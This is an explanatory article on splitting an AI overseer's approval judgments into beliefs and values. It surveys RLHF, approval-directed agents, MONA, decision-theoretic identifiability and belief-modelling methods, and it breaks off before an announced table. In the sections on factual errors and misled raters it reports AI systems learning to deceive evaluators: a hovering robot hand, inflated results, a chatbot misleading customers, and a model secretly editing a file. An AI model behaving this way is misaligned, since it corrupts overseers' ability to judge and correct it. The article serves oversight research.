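# Separating an overseer's factual beliefs from their values in judgments of approval

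## What does it mean to split an approval judgment into beliefs and values?

An approval judgment is a person's rating of an action by an AI system, or their choice between two actions. This person is called the overseer, and developers use overseers' judgments to train and steer AI systems. Each judgment depends on the overseer's beliefs about what the system did and how probable the various outcomes are, and on their values, which determine how good or bad they consider each outcome. Neither the beliefs nor the values can be inferred from a rating of "good" alone, because it may come from an overseer who thinks an accident is unlikely or from one who expects the accident and does not mind it.

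Splitting an approval judgment into beliefs and values means separating the part that should change with better information from the part that shouldn't. If an overseer approves a plan because of a wrong estimate of its risks, better information could fix the error, and the overseer would presumably want it fixed. But an overseer who cares little about a risk that others find grave has made no error of that sort, and a system that "corrected" them would override their wishes. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, represents beliefs and values separately, as probabilities and utilities, whereas human ratings mix them together.

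### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known use of approval judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what human raters prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots, with a "human overseer" in place of a programmed score. The software selected pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, a person chose the better clip, marked the two as equally good, or said they could not compare them. A neural network learned to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour so that the clips' total rewards predicted the person's choices, and the agent trained to maximise this predicted reward.

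If r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of two clips, the network predicts that the person prefers clip 1 with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Contractors took three to five seconds to rate an average pair of clips, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for applying RLHF to language models. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now only one component of post-training, the set of methods that turn a raw language model into a usable one. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers also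 use reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which doesn't require human approval. Human preferences are still used where quality is hard to quantify. Developers usually train on rankings of answers and treat scores for single answers as supplementary. Some early projects let raters mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale but reduced each rating to a binary signal before training.

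After that reduction, the training signal records which answer the rater chose, but not what the rater expected each answer to lead to. The 2017 formula has no term for expectations either, since it adds up rewards for the behaviour inside the clip. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that people also judge decisions by comparing the futures they imagine, not just by realised outcomes. If that is right, a reward model fitted to their choices reflects their forecasts as well as their wishes.

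### Approval as a guide to action

In 2014, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, described a design for AI based on approval. *Approval directed agents*, an article on the technical explanation website Arbital, sets out the design using a human called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh is the overseer, but he seldom actually rates anything because Arthur relies on predictions of his ratings. The imagined Hugh can have hours to think, powerful computers, many assistants and even the benefit of hindsight.

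Christiano advises Hugh to rate actions by their expected consequences, so that if he expects action a to turn out better than action b, he gives a the higher rating. The size of the ratings matters as well as their order. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows for sure whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01. Arthur therefore drives across, even though a collapse would be a disaster and a needless detour only a nuisance. One of Christiano's remedies is to rate actions in proportion to the utilities of their possible outcomes. If a safe crossing is rated 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, but this is now lower than the detour's 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour.

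Christiano acknowledges that this design makes the agent's conduct depend on what the overseer can foresee. An optimal agent might achieve things that Hugh would welcome but cannot anticipate. In chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good rather than the moves that are good, as an optimal agent should. Whichever of the two is less able therefore limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano also warns that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent that maximises his approval might find exactly those actions.

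*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, applies a related idea to reinforcement learning. An ordinary agent learns to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, so it can learn long strategies that no human understands. A MONA agent maximises only the reward for its next step. That reward includes an approval term, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects, so all the agent's incentive to plan ahead comes from the overseer's predictions. In the paper's experiments, better foresight in the approval term produced better behaviour, though noisy foresight could also work well.

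An overseer who rates actions by their own foresight can reject good ones. In its second game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players took for a blunder and understood only after the game to be brilliant. Such an overseer would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback because a strategy that nobody understands may also be a harmful one that the reward does not penalise.

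### The decomposition

Rating by expected consequences has a standard mathematical form:

approval(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

Here p(o | a) is the probability that the overseer gives to outcome o if the AI takes action a. The utility u(o) is a number for how good or bad the overseer takes that outcome to be. The probabilities are the overseer's beliefs and the utilities are their values. Belief substitution replaces p with someone else's predictions, q, and recomputes the sum with the overseer's own utilities:

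corrected approval(a) = Σ q(o | a) × u(o)

Suppose an overseer must choose between two plans. Plan A is worth 10 to them if it succeeds and −20 if it has a side effect. Plan B is worth 6 for certain. The overseer puts the chance of the side effect at 5%, so plan A scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, and they approve it. The true chance is 30%, which gives plan A a score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, so plan B is the better choice. The correction changes the probability of the side effect but not how much the overseer dislikes it, which is still −20.

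If s is the chance of the side effect, plan A scores 10 − 30s, which beats plan B as long as s is below 2/15, or about 13%. Valuing plan B at 6 on this scale therefore means being indifferent between plan B and a version of plan A whose side effect has a 2 in 15 chance. An overseer who estimated s at 5% when it was really 12% would rate plan A too high (8.5 instead of 6.4) but would still choose the better plan, because both percentages are below the threshold.

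Overestimating a risk also leads to bad judgments. If the overseer put the risk at 30% when it was really 5%, they would reject a plan worth 8.5 in favor of one worth 6. Move 37 fits this pattern, and a fix that only made overseers more cautious would make such errors worse.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on RLHF, uses the same structure. It defines a person's "foresight value" as the expected utility under that person's own prediction of future outcomes, with their preferences as a separate parameter. Its "hindsight value" keeps the preferences but takes the beliefs about the state of the world from a world model, which is software that simulates what happens next. In the notation above, p changes and u stays fixed.

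Using the formula means assuming that only one pair of p and u fits an overseer's ratings, and that approval concerns only outcomes. Both assumptions are open to doubt.

### Three kinds of factual error

An overseer seldom has a ready-made probability for each outcome. They see some evidence x, perhaps a video or a written report, and infer from it what the AI did. They form a view of what the AI will go on to do, which depends on its abilities, and from both they predict the result. With a for the action, c for the AI's later conduct and o for the outcome, the sum becomes:

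approval(x) = Σ P(a | x) × P(c | a) × P(o | a, c) × u(o), summed over a, c and o

Each of the three probabilities can be wrong while the other two are right, and the utilities can be in perfect order throughout.

An error about what the AI did is an error in P(a | x). *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes believed that the hand was grasping the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Their values were sound, since they wanted the ball grasped, but their false belief led them to give positive feedback, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

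Such errors can arise when raters do not observe everything that happens. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) argues that RLHF can produce deception in this situation, and gives the example of an AI that manages someone's assets and tells them the assets are growing when they are not. Raters who observe everything can still make errors. Lang and Forré point out that a person can see every line of an attempted mathematical proof and lack the competence to tell whether it is correct.

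Lang and Forré propose a version of the decomposition for these cases. A person cares about certain features of the AI's behaviour, such as "the ball is in the hand", and attaches a value to each. The true worth of the behaviour is the sum of those values, each weighted by how far the feature is present. The person's feedback is the same sum, except that the weights are how far the person believes each feature to be present. These weights need not be probabilities, but the beliefs can still be mistaken while the values stay fixed.

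An overseer who knows what the AI did but misjudges its consequences has an error in P(o | a, c). Liang and colleagues studied this kind of error in chatbots that advise customers. In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot says that two of the options have it when none does. The customer is pleased with the advice, buys a television, and is disappointed. The researchers set true utility at −1 for a purchase that missed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and a positive value for a suitable purchase, which was higher the closer the price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When they trained a chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction climbed steadily while true utility fell below zero. A large language model played the customers and gave the ratings, so the result is stronger evidence that the mechanism exists than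 of how gullible people are. The mechanism is still worrying because the customer's forecast came from the chatbot being rated, and an AI rewarded for approval has an incentive to encourage the optimistic beliefs that produce it.

A rater's mistaken beliefs about what the AI can do are errors in P(c | a). *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with two routes, a quick one along the edge of a cliff and a long one that stays well away from it. A flawless driver should take the cliff road. But a rater who prefers that road because they assume the trained car will drive flawlessly teaches an imperfect car to drive where its mistakes are fatal. The rater can make this error even if they know everything about the road and the cliff.

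A smaller model from the same paper gives the exact condition. A safe action yields 0, and a risky action leads to a point where the agent can win or lose. If the agent will choose the losing move more than half the time, the safe action is better, and a rater who trusts the agent to win will wrongly recommend the risky one. Dandekar and colleagues therefore include the rater's beliefs about the agent in their preference formula, whereas an earlier model assumed that raters imagine perfect play. In their study with human participants, priming people with different impressions of the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. They argue that raters should judge with an accurate view of what the agent will be able to do after training, and that assuming perfection is often a mistake.

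In the running example, any of the three could explain the overseer's figure of 5%. The overseer might have relied on a report of a safety check that the AI never ran, might not know how fragile the surroundings are, or might overestimate the AI's skill. To illustrate the last case, suppose the side effect has a 5% chance when the AI carries out plan A cleanly and a 55% chance when it slips, and that it slips half the time. The true chance is then 30%, but an overseer who assumes the AI won't slip will say 5%. Correcting the first error takes a better record of the action, the second a better forecast of the world, and the third a better measure of the AI's skill.

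The distinction between consequences and abilities is sometimes hard to draw, but the damage is the same. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who wants an agent to reach a safe state and avoid an unsafe one. The agent can press either of two switches, and the supervisor has confused which switch leads where. The supervisor writes a reward function, a rule that scores the agent's behaviour, and the agent that maximises it ends up in the unsafe state. The paper shows that no reward function could both satisfy this supervisor and produce the result they want, because any rule that worked would look wrong to someone who had the switches reversed. The supervisor's goal was clear, but by specifying the means, they put a false belief into the objective. Only the desired end state is the same in the supervisor's picture of the task and in the real task.

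### Four repairs and two tests

Four repairs are meant to remove such errors. A belief model is an explicit account of what the overseer thought was happening, which lets developers attribute praise for a grasped ball to grasping, whatever the hand was really doing. Belief substitution keeps the overseer's utilities but replaces their predictions with better ones, for instance from a more accurate forecaster. In hindsight feedback, the overseer gives a rating after seeing a real or simulated outcome, whereas in ordinary foresight feedback they rely on their own prediction. Informed approval is what the overseer would approve of if they had more or better information. Christiano's definition already uses this idea, since it refers to the rating Hugh would give after considering an action at length.

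Each of these can be tested by whether it removes the factual error and whether it preserves the overseer's values. On Arbital, Christiano raises the second question about his own proposal, noting that very long reflection might change a person's priorities or make them care less about the real world. He prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours, which is close enough to ordinary life that Hugh's values and beliefs should not drift far. This gives up some correction for some safety, since a few hours may not be enough to find the mistake.

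A repair can fail even when it leads the overseer to the correct choice. Suppose an alarming presentation leaves the overseer's estimate for plan A at 5% but lowers the utility they assign to the side effect from −20 to −100. Plan A now scores 4.5 and plan B wins, as it should, but the factual error remains and the overseer's values are distorted. Suppose instead that the overseer learns the true figure of 30%, but sees the side effect described so often that it comes to seem ordinary, and its utility rises from −20 to −1. Plan A then scores 6.7, and the overseer approves it again despite having every fact correct.

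## Can the two parts be recovered from ratings alone?

Belief substitution needs the overseer's utilities, and a developer who has only ratings must infer them. The developer can do this with enough ratings if only one pair of beliefs and utilities fits them. If many pairs fit, more ratings of the same kind won't help, and the developer has to choose between the pairs on other grounds. Whether the ratings determine a single pair is a question of identifiability, which decision theorists were studying long before anyone trained a language model.

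### What Savage's theorem gives

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring a person's belief in an event by the bets they would accept on it. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a theorem, which Baccelli (2019) restates in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. The theorem is about a person choosing between acts. An act determines what the person gets in each possible state of the world, and a state resolves everything they are unsure about. If the person's choices obey Savage's axioms, which are rules of consistency, then there is a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities once a zero point and a unit are chosen.

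In the running example, the overseer is unsure whether the surroundings are fragile. Plan A has its side effect if they are fragile and succeeds if they are sturdy. One could measure the overseer's belief by offering two bets with the same prize. The first pays out if the surroundings are fragile, and the second pays out if a fair draw from twenty tickets picks ticket 7. An overseer who is indifferent between the bets seems to think the surroundings have a 5% chance of being fragile, the same as the chance of drawing ticket 7.

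This inference holds only if the prize is worth as much to the overseer in fragile surroundings as in sturdy ones. Savage's unique probability depends on that assumption, which economists call state-independent utility. The decomposition in the previous section relies on it too, because it gives each outcome a single utility, u(o), whatever the state. Savage's theorem also requires preferences among all possible acts, including some that nobody could arrange, such as enjoying plan A's success in surroundings certain to ruin it. A set of RLHF comparisons covers very few of these acts.

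### One set of choices, many pairs

Suppose the surroundings are a workshop whose equipment is fragile only when worn out, and the overseer plans to scrap worn-out equipment anyway. They might then care less about anything that happens if the equipment is fragile, including winning a prize. Their indifference between the two bets could come from believing there is a 30% chance that the equipment is fragile and placing a low value on winning if it is.

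Baccelli gives a general method for changing the probabilities and utilities without changing the choices they predict. It starts with probabilities and utilities that fit the choices, where the probability p(s) of each state s is above zero. The method replaces p(s) with any other probabilities q(s) that are also above zero, and multiplies every utility in state s by p(s)/q(s). Each term of the new sum is q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u, which equals p(s) × u, so every act keeps its old score.

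Raising the overseer's probability of fragility from 5% to 30% therefore means multiplying utilities in the fragile state by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth, and utilities in the sturdy state by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.357. The utility of success goes from 10 to 13.57, and that of the side effect from −20 to −3.33. Plan B's result can occur in either state, so its utility of 6 becomes 8.14 in the sturdy state and 1 in the fragile one. Plan A still scores 0.7 × 13.57 + 0.3 × (−3.33) = 8.5, and plan B still scores 0.7 × 8.14 + 0.3 × 1 = 6. The ticket test can't separate the two descriptions either. If the prize is worth 10 on the original scale, both bets are worth 0.5 before and after the rescaling.

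The table shows three pairs that fit the same choices, and what happens to each when a developer inserts the true probability of 30%.

| Believed chance of fragility | Success | Side effect | Plan B if sturdy / if fragile | Scores of A and B | Scores after inserting 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | −20 | 6 / 6 | 8.5 and 6 | 1 and 6 |
| 30% | 13.57 | −3.33 | 8.14 / 1 | 8.5 and 6 | 8.5 and 6 |
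| 50% | 19 | −2 | 11.4 / 0.6 | 8.5 and 6 | 12.7 and 8.16 |

With the 5% pair, correcting the belief to the true figure of 30% moves the overseer to plan B. With the 30% pair, there is nothing to correct. If the overseer really believes 5% and the developer attributes 30% to them, the factual error goes uncorrected. If the overseer really believes 30% and the developer attributes 5%, the developer overrides an overseer who had the facts right and did not much mind the side effect. However, the developer may not need to know the exact belief, because inserting 30% switches the choice to plan B for any attributed belief below about 12.8% and leaves plan A ahead for any belief above that.

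*State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) traces the problem to the choice of what counts as a constant outcome. Its example uses two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state. In a simple version, a dollar buys one pound in the first state and two pounds in the second, and a person is indifferent between winning a pound in the first state and winning a pound in the second. If a pound has the same value in both states, the person thinks the states equally probable. But the same person would find a dollar in the second state twice as attractive as a dollar in the first. If the dollar has constant value instead, the probabilities are one third and two thirds. Both descriptions have state-independent utilities and fit the person's choices equally well.

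Karni (2008) argues in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that even if a person's beliefs really are probabilities, and the person chooses exactly as Savage's axioms require, no choice among Savage's acts can test whether the probabilities derived from his theorem match those beliefs. The theorem relies on the convention that a constant outcome has the same utility in every state, which the axioms do not imply. Ramsey's approach starts from an event that the person does not care about in itself, but Baccelli objects that choices alone cannot identify such an event.

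The convention can cause errors when the person's information changes, because the pairs all predict the same choices only while that information stays the same. Karni cites an insurance problem in which the customer can influence the risk. An insurer can represent the customer's present preferences correctly with the wrong probabilities and utilities, and then misjudge what the customer will prefer after learning something new. The insurer may then offer a policy that the customer is happy to accept but that gives the customer the wrong incentives. Correcting an overseer's factual beliefs also changes their information, so the choice between pairs matters there too.

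Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics, drops Savage's division into states and outcomes and gives every proposition both a probability and a desirability. Different probabilities, paired with different desirabilities, can still fit a person's preferences equally well unless desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. If there is a limit, one can raise the probabilities of propositions the person likes, lower those of propositions they dislike, and adjust the desirabilities so that every preference stays the same.

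### Overseers who are not rational

The rescaling multiplies utilities by positive numbers, so it never reverses the order of outcomes within a state. In fragile surroundings, for example, the side effect remains worse than plan B's result. If the overseer may be irrational, even this order can't be recovered from the ratings.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation (the person's policy). The observer tries to explain the policy with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, the process that turns wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, so an overseer's false beliefs would belong there.

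They first prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, since a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward. Observation therefore cannot rule out any reward function, and watching for longer does not help because the observer is already assumed to know the whole policy. They add, based on earlier work about corrupted rewards, that whatever an AI does without knowing the reward function, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

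Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the usual scientific preference for simple explanations does not identify the true pair of planner and reward. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must generate the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than that. In one, the person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do, and always takes the largest immediate reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any pair that fits also gives a pair that fits, and adds almost no complexity. An overseer who approves plan A may therefore want it to succeed and be good at judging plans, or may want it to fail and be reliably bad at judging them.

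The proofs cover the absurd pairs and the reversed ones. They assume a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the true pair could have the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, citing the detail it would need. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and a full account would have to quantify the effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

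"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. The paper compares this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree on when someone else is being irrational. For overseers, a modest assumption might be that people usually act on the probabilities they state, or that someone dismayed by an accident did not want it.

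Such assumptions are open to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, in which people disagreed about which answer was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's judgments about their own irrationality are useful evidence, but they can depend on how and when one asks.

### What repeated choices add

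Most applied work makes the strong normative assumption that people choose well, apart from some randomness. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that rely on it. Dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics, infers preferences and beliefs from decisions over time. Inverse reinforcement learning, a set of machine-learning methods, infers a reward function from behaviour.

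Both fields often use the exponential formula that Christiano and colleagues applied to pairs of clips. With scores of 8.5 and 6, it predicts that the overseer will choose plan A about 92% of the time. An observer can take the natural logarithm of the odds to recover the gap between the scores, 2.5. The randomness in the overseer's choices therefore lets the observer learn how strong a preference is as well as its direction. But the observer can recover only the gap, and every row of the table above predicts the same 92%.

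When actions have later consequences, an action's score depends on its immediate reward, the person's beliefs about what will follow, and the weight they give to the future. With two situations and two actions, behaviour shows only how often the person takes the first action in each situation. That gives two numbers, but there are nine unknowns: four rewards, four probabilities of what happens next, and a discount factor for the future.

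Econometricians often reduce the unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption doesn't suit a developer who wants to correct an overseer's mistaken beliefs, because it implies there are none. Suppose an analyst knows that the overseer values success at 10 and plan B at 6, and that they score plan A at 8.5. If the analyst assumes the overseer believes the true 30% chance of the side effect, and writes x for its utility, then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × x = 8.5, so x = 5. The analyst concludes that the overseer finds the side effect almost as good as plan B, when its real utility is −20, and so mistakes the overseer's false belief for a strange preference.

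Even when the beliefs and the discount factor are known, recovering the rewards requires a further restriction. One option is an anchor action, whose reward is known in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial-fiction readers in which Lee and colleagues used quitting the series as the anchor and set its reward to zero. A wrong anchor is hard to detect because the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust show that families of reward functions produce the same behaviour under the present probabilities but different behaviour under new ones. A developer who swaps in better predictions changes the probabilities, so a reward function that fits every rating may still give the wrong correction. Rawat and Rust also cite findings that some predictions about changed conditions are the same for every reward function that fits. This holds to a limited extent in the running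 example, where the corrected choice is plan B for every attributed belief below 12.8%.

### Asking the overseer

Economists in Savage's tradition accept only choices as evidence, and Baccelli follows them for the sake of argument, but an AI developer can also ask the overseer what they believe. If the overseer puts the chance of fragility at 5%, that identifies one row of the table. The decision theorist Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, thinks that true probabilities can come only from "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Such reports may be unreliable, since the overseer may have made up the 5% when asked and may have based the rating on a different hunch. Lang and Forré also show, for belief models, that knowing the beliefs does not always determine the values.

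A developer can also start from the values and work back to the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis servers by Anderson and colleagues, who could take the rewards to be 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the rewards fixed and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer from the players' choices how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. An overseer's rewards are less obvious, but the developer can ask the overseer to rate plan A supposing that it has worked, and again supposing that it has had its side effect. If these ratings are 10 and −20, and the overseer rates the plan 8.5 without either supposition, then 10 − 30s = 8.5, where s is the chance the overseer gives the side effect, so s is 5%.

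This calculation assumes that the overseer uses the same scale for all three ratings, and that an accident seems as bad when they imagine it as certain as when they weigh it as a risk. It also leaves open whether an outcome is worth the same in every state. Schervish and colleagues have a theorem that does not assume it is. They use hypothetical acts in which a separate experiment determines both the state and the prize, and show that preferences among such acts yield a unique utility for each prize in each state.

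Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the surroundings are fragile, and the overseer must choose a plan before the toss. Under the 5% pair, plan A is worth (10 − 20)/2 = −5 and plan B is worth 6, so the overseer should choose plan B. Under the 30% pair, plan A is worth 5.12 and plan B is worth 4.57, so the overseer should choose plan A. This single choice rules out one of the two pairs, because the coin's 50% chance replaces the overseer's own estimate. The method works only if the overseer can set that estimate aside and judge as if the coin decided.

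### Changing the situation

A developer can watch the same person in several real situations instead of asking about hypothetical ones. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability arises mainly because rescaling all rewards, or adding a constant to them, never changes behaviour, so it does little harm. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two meaningfully different reward functions produce the same behaviour in the environment under study. In the paper's simulations of agents in 10-by-10 mazes, with rewards between 0 and 10, even the best result from a single maze had an error above 5.

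Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design any environment can remove the experimental kind. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states through a series of paired choices. For every other state, they offer the agent a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. For d states and a maximum error of ε, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. In the running example, the gamble is between success and the side effect, and the 2 in 15 threshold from the previous section gives plan B a value of 6.

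The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, that the experimenter sees its full policy, that its rewards are not all equal and that it acts on the true odds. An overseer with mistaken beliefs violates the last assumption. Suppose they underestimate every chance of a side effect by a factor of six, just as they took 30% for 5%. They will be indifferent when the real chance is 80%, and the experimenter will calculate plan B's value as 10 − 30 × 0.8 = −14 instead of 6. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different probabilities can identify the rewards up to a constant, but a misinformed overseer would cause the same kind of error there. If the overseer's rationality is entirely unknown, Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no number of environments is enough.

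The variation can also come from the person's influence over which state occurs, which economists call moral hazard. Karni gives the example of someone who diets to reduce their risk of a heart attack and also buys health insurance. Jacques Drèze argued in 1961 that such influence makes beliefs identifiable, and Karni's theory uses the same idea to derive unique probabilities from choices. One of its axioms is that once an effect such as a heart attack has occurred, how strongly the person prefers one payment to another does not depend on their earlier action or information.

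To see why influence helps, suppose the overseer can reinforce the surroundings at no cost, and thinks this cuts the chance of fragility from 5% to 1%. They would reinforce before plan A, but not before a bet that pays out in fragile surroundings. Any rescaling must now use the same multipliers for the probabilities with and without reinforcement. Dividing 95% and 5% by the earlier multipliers of 1.357 and one sixth gives 70% and 30%. Dividing 99% and 1% by the same multipliers gives 73% and 6%, which do not add up to 100%, so the rescaling to 70% and 30% no longer fits.

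Baccelli proves the general result. If the person's influence gives rise to as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, no alternative pair with state-dependent utilities fits the choices. With two states, two different sets are enough. The result also requires that:

- some pair with state-independent utilities and probabilities that depend on the act fits the choices;
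- there is a best act and a worst one;
- the sets of probabilities are finite in number, and each gives every state some chance;
- exerting the influence costs the person nothing, or the same amount however they use it;
- if utilities depend on the state, they do so in the same way for every act.

Baccelli adds that probabilities can sometimes be identified without influence. Some people are so cautious that they consider several probabilities for each state and judge every act by the least favourable. The probabilities they use also vary between acts, so the same theorem can identify them, but these probabilities mix belief with dislike of uncertainty. Choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values for someone who maximises expected utility and cannot influence the state. Most people who rate chatbot answers have no such influence, but an overseer does if they can add safeguards before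 a plan goes ahead.

### Overseers who are still learning

An overseer's beliefs may also change while they work. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning which actions are best, such as a film viewer trying different genres. The learner sees the reward of each action they take, but the observer sees only the actions.

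They first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed action shrinks towards zero. If the total shortfall after T steps is at most f(T), an observer can guess each time that the learner's latest action is the best one. The total loss from these guesses is then at most 1 + f(T), or |S| + f(T) when there are |S| different situations. The observer cannot in general learn anything else about the rewards. A learner who always takes the same action may value all actions equally or may value only that one, and any guess will be far from at least one of these possibilities at every step. Likewise, an overseer who always approves plan A over plan B might prefer it slightly or strongly, and belief substitution requires knowing which.

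An observer can infer more from a learner who makes mistakes in a regular way. A Boltzmann learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward), where β measures how consistently they pick the action that looks better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner's estimates approach the true rewards, so their total error grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. The observer counts how often the learner takes each action and inverts the formula to estimate the rewards. If the learner's total error grows like the square root of T, the observer's grows at nearly the same rate with high probability, and the average error per step shrinks towards zero. The observer must know β and fix the sum of the rewards, and the bound applies only after the learner has tried every action at least once. The bound is also weak when some action is very rare. The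 claim that an observer can match the learner's choice probabilities equally well is still a conjecture.

The learner in these proofs sees real rewards. A rater who never finds out whether plan A had its side effect gets no such feedback, and their estimate of the risk may stay at 5% indefinitely. An observer counting this rater's choices would recover plan A's 2.5-point lead over plan B, but that lead would still reflect the rater's factual error.

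## Can feedback be reinterpreted by modelling what the overseer believed?

Ratings alone do not reveal what the overseer believed, but a developer can try to find this out another way and use it to interpret the ratings. When the simulated robot hand seemed to grasp a ball but only hovered in front of it, evaluators approved, and a standard reward model would learn from their approval that hovering is good. A developer who knows that the evaluators thought the hand was holding the ball can treat their approval as approval of grasping instead. This corrects the factual error and keeps the evaluators' values, without anyone having to rate the clips again.

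### Raters who were misled

The robot hand example dates from 2017, and by 2024 researchers were finding similar errors in language models. Lang and Forré cite a study from that year by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF could make language models better at convincing people than at being right. Evaluators with limited time or competence overrated answers and computer programs. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues, a language model changed a file without a simulated evaluator knowing, and the evaluator then wrongly believed that a checklist was complete. Cloud and colleagues used a simulated overseer that did not know whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost.

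Lang and colleagues analysed the general problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, also from 2024. They considered raters who see only part of what happens, while the reward model receives the full record. The reward model then attaches the raters' approval to events they never saw. An AI trained this way may make its results look better than they are ("deceptive inflation") and may sacrifice real performance to make a good impression ("overjustification"). In small theoretical examples, a developer could learn more from the same feedback by modelling what the raters believed.

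That analysis represents a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic because people do not form such probabilities and developers could not write them all down, so they model beliefs about features instead.

### Features, strengths and values

Lang and Forré's two sums, introduced earlier, can be written with t for a feature's true strength, b for the strength the overseer believes it has, and v for its value:

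true worth = Σ t × v

feedback = Σ b × v

The method assumes that the developer knows the list of features, each feature's true strength in every possible behaviour, and its believed strength in every clip that the overseer rates. It also assumes that the overseer can report the second sum, which combines the values with the believed strengths, as an exact number. Only the values are unknown, so the developer looks for values that reproduce the ratings. The developer then combines those values with the true strengths to calculate the worth of what the AI really did.

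Modelling the overseer's beliefs helps only if the features are easier to know than the values. A developer could always use a single feature called "goodness", whose true strength is the behaviour's worth and whose believed strength is the rating. This model fits perfectly, but the developer would have to know the behaviour's worth already to build it.

Several sets of values may reproduce the same ratings. If the developer changes some of the values in a set that fits, the new set also fits exactly when the changes, multiplied by the believed strengths, add up to zero for every rated clip. Lang and Forré call the belief model complete if no such change affects the true worth of any behaviour that could occur, in which case the remaining uncertainty is harmless.

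A belief model is complete if the true strengths of every possible behaviour can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the believed strengths in the rated clips. Applying the same multiples to the ratings gives the behaviour's true worth. This works even if the overseer is wrong about many clips, as long as their beliefs vary enough from clip to clip. Completeness does not depend on the ratings, so a developer with a belief model could check a planned set of clips before anyone rates them.

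### A case with two features

Suppose an overseer values a grasp at 10 and a scratch on the tabletop at −4, and the developer knows neither number. In clip 1, the hand grasps the ball cleanly. In clip 2, it hovers in front of the ball and scratches the tabletop, but the overseer thinks it has grasped the ball. The table gives the strengths of grasp and scratch, in that order, for two camera positions.

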